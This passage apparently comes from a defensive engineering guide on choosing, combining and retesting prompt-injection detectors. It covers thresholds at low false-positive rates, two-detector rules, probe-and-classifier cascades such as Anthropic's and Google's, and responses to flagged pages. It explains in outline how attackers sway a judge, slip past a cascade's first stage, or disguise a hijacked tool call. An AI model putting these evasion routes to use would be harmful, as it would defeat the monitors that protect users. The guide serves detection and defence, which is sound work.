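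AUROC can mislead a team that needs a very low FPR. In the same tests, the first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.874, and InjecGuard, another detector with a classification head, had 0.765. But at a 1% FPR, Prompt Guard caught 12.8% of the attacks and InjecGuard caught 20.4%.

The company also can't reuse someone else's threshold. To reach a 1% FPR on Jacob and colleagues' data, the first Prompt Guard needed a threshold of 0.99988, while Biswas's threshold for the larger Prompt Guard 2 was 0.004. The team should score benign pages from its own application and choose the threshold that produces a tolerable number of false alarms. It should then measure the error rates on different pages. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the evaluation data and say they should have used a separate set.

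A detector needs fine-grained scores for a team to set its threshold precisely. The Singapore judges report a verdict and one of three confidence levels, which gives only six possible scores. If a threshold of 1.0, the highest score, still produces too many false alarms, the team can't raise it. Using the score from a classification head or a label token avoids this problem.

### Two detectors on the same text

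A second detector can catch attacks that the first one misses. Suppose detector A has a 30% FNR, detector B has a 40% FNR, and each flags 1% of benign texts. If their errors are independent, combining them gives these rates:

| Rule | FNR | FPR | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 30% | 1% | 6.5% |
| Flag if either flags | 12% | 1.99% | 4.2% |
| Flag only if both flag | 58% | 0.01% | 81% |

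Under the first combined rule, an attack gets through only if both detectors miss it, so the team multiplies their miss rates (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). A benign text gets through only if neither detector flags it, so the FPR is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99. The last column again assumes one attack per 1,000 messages.

It is optimistic to assume that the two detectors miss attacks independently, because two encoders trained on the same public collections will tend to miss the same ones. If B misses everything that A misses, the FNR stays at 30% and B adds only false alarms. The team should also compare the pair with a single detector at a lower threshold. For Jacob and colleagues' best model, doubling the FPR from 0.5% to 1% raised recall by seven points.

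Le and colleagues combined judges by taking a weighted average of their scores. Four of ten pairs had a higher F1 than the better judge alone, and the largest gain was 0.024. Only two of ten groups of three improved on their best pair, and none of the five groups of four improved on their best trio. Large language models apparently agree too often for combining their scores to help much.

A template-free encoder and a judge are a more promising pair, because they fail in different ways. The sentence that swayed Biswas's Qwen judge raised the encoders' scores. Under the "either" rule, trying to instruct the judge is therefore more likely to set off the encoder, and an attacker who uses bland language still has to get past the judge. The team would still have to accept false alarms from both detectors.

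### A cheap detector in front of an expensive one

In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute scores every text and sends only the suspicious ones to a detector that uses more. If the first uses c₁ units of compute per text, the second uses c₂, and the first passes on a share q of the texts, the average compute per text is c₁ + q × c₂.

Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons works this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first tested a cascade in which the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The cascade therefore used, on average, about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that.

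They then replaced the first stage with a linear probe on the chat model's own activations. The chat model already computes these, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe's readout is a linear head, and training averages its raw scores over neighboring tokens so that one stray token can't trigger a flag. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier. The separate classifiers in the earlier experiments were fine-tuned versions of Claude Haiku with calibrated thresholds. A threshold requires a numerical score, which either a head or a label token could supply.

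The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and used less than a fortieth as much computation as the single large classifier that development started from. The 2025 version of the defence refused 0.38% of traffic and increased computation by 23%. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no single jailbreak got the final system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The intermediate cascade also held up in the main tests, but experts working outside that program broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

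*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's production probes use two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, flags it if the score is at or above τ₂, and sends it to a prompted language model if the score is in between. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The paper also reports a cascade that beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending Flash no more than about 2% of prompts. The language model can't change the result for prompts that score outside the middle range, which should limit the damage if a prompt manages to sway it.

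Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combined its token scores because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging can hide a few high-scoring tokens in a long text. If 20 tokens of a 2,000-token page score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94 and the page looks harmless. Their MultiMax probe takes the highest token score from each of several small heads and adds them up, so harmless tokens can't lower the total.

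Both systems detect misuse by the user. Anthropic's looks for misuse related to weapons, and Google's for misuse related to cyberattacks. Their error rates don't show how well the same designs would detect a prompt injection in a supplier's page. Kramár and colleagues also say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The main security risk in a cascade is that the first detector clears an attack, because the second then never examines it. If the first detector forwards 98% of attacks and the second flags 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches 88%. But an attacker who learns to get past the first detector evades the whole cascade, however good the second is. The first threshold should therefore be low enough to forward even slightly suspicious texts, and the team should run its adaptive tests against the first detector alone as well as against the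 whole cascade.

### What to do with a flag

If 6.5% of flagged messages are real attacks, blocking every flagged message would stop about 14 innocent ones for each attack. That might be acceptable if an attack could empty a bank account. Users of an assistant that summarizes web pages would probably not tolerate it, so a milder response than blocking makes more sense there.

One option is to remove the suspicious sentences and keep the rest of the page, which can limit the harm from false alarms. Chen and colleagues split flagged documents into sentences, ran the detector on each one and deleted those it flagged. With Llama3-8B as the target, plain injections at the end of a document succeeded 46.9% of the time without a defense and 3.1% with this one. The success rate of injections that imitated a finished task fell from 75.8% to 14.4%. The detector wrongly flagged one clean document in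 eight, but accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 78% because the deleted sentences rarely contained the answer.

Chen and colleagues' encoder was better than their Qwen detector on whole documents but worse on single sentences, so a team that plans to delete individual sentences should test the detector on sentences.

Another option is to let the assistant read a flagged page but withhold its tools until the user confirms the next action. The company can also check the action instead of the page. Shi and colleagues tested a classifier that receives the user's request and the assistant's proposed tool call but never the outside text. It looks for mismatches between the two, such as a proposed email when the user asked only for a summary. Shi and colleagues call this the strongest of the defenses they tested, even against adaptive attacks. It fails when the attacker's goal resembles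 the user's, for example when the user asks the assistant to forward work emails and the injection changes only the address. An attacker can also reach the classifier by making the assistant write instructions into the tool call, but this requires subverting the assistant and then the classifier.

A detector can run at the same time as the target model, so it need not delay the reply much. If the detector flags the prompt, the application discards the reply. With an agent, the application must also hold back every tool call until the detector has finished, because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

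### Retesting

An operator sees the false alarms but not the missed attacks. Reading a random sample of passed messages doesn't help much. In the base-rate example, the 989,310 messages that pass include 300 attacks, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would usually find none. The team has to plant known attacks in test traffic and count how many the detector catches.

Some changes make a retest necessary even if the operator hasn't altered the detector. A probe depends on the target model's activations, so a new target model requires a new probe. The provider may update a hosted judge, and even an unchanged judge can give different answers to the same input, as Le and colleagues observed at a sampling temperature of zero. A new source of documents can change the false-positive rate as much as a new detector would.

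The planted attacks also become outdated. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing injections optimized against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5, but new attacks optimized against Gemini 2.5 succeeded up to 94.6% of the time. They say that if they had reused only the old set, they would have concluded that the new model was more robust than it was. Developers can likewise overestimate the robustness of a detector they trained on last year's attacks.

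### Results to demand before trusting a detector

- **Raw counts.** The developer should give the number of attacks and benign texts flagged at one fixed threshold, separately for each source, and say which data set that threshold. Percentages alone can hide swapped labels.
- **Enough benign texts.** If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 texts, its true FPR is probably below 0.1%. GPT-5.1's three false alarms in 770 are compatible with anything from about 0.1% to 1.1%.
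- **Unfamiliar sources.** The test should include collections absent from training, with a check for overlap that covers translations. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports an overlap of at least 27.1% on its Russian injection set and warns that its single-language check can't clear the English version.
- **Hard benign texts.** These should include pages with legitimate instructions and articles that quote injections.
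- **Instructions to the detector.** The tester should add a request for a benign verdict, a request for an attack verdict and an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the same texts, and report the verdicts that change in each direction.
- **Template imitation.** If the detector has a template, the test needs imitations before and after the attack, with both harmless and harmful decoys.
- **An adaptive attack.** The report should state what the attacker could see and how many tries it had, and give both the share of texts that passed the detector and the share that also worked on a target model.
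- **Long pages.** The attack should appear at the start, in the middle and at the end, including beyond the detector's token limit.
- **Unreadable replies.** For a guard that writes its verdict, the developer should report how often the parser found no label and what the application did then.
- **Slow cases.** *The Mirror Design Pattern* lists 49 milliseconds for the smaller Prompt Guard 2, but the slowest 5% of texts took 324 milliseconds or more. The operator should measure this on its own hardware.
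- **A matched pair, if the developer claims that the head makes the detector safer.** The two versions should differ only in the output layer, and the developer should train each several times.
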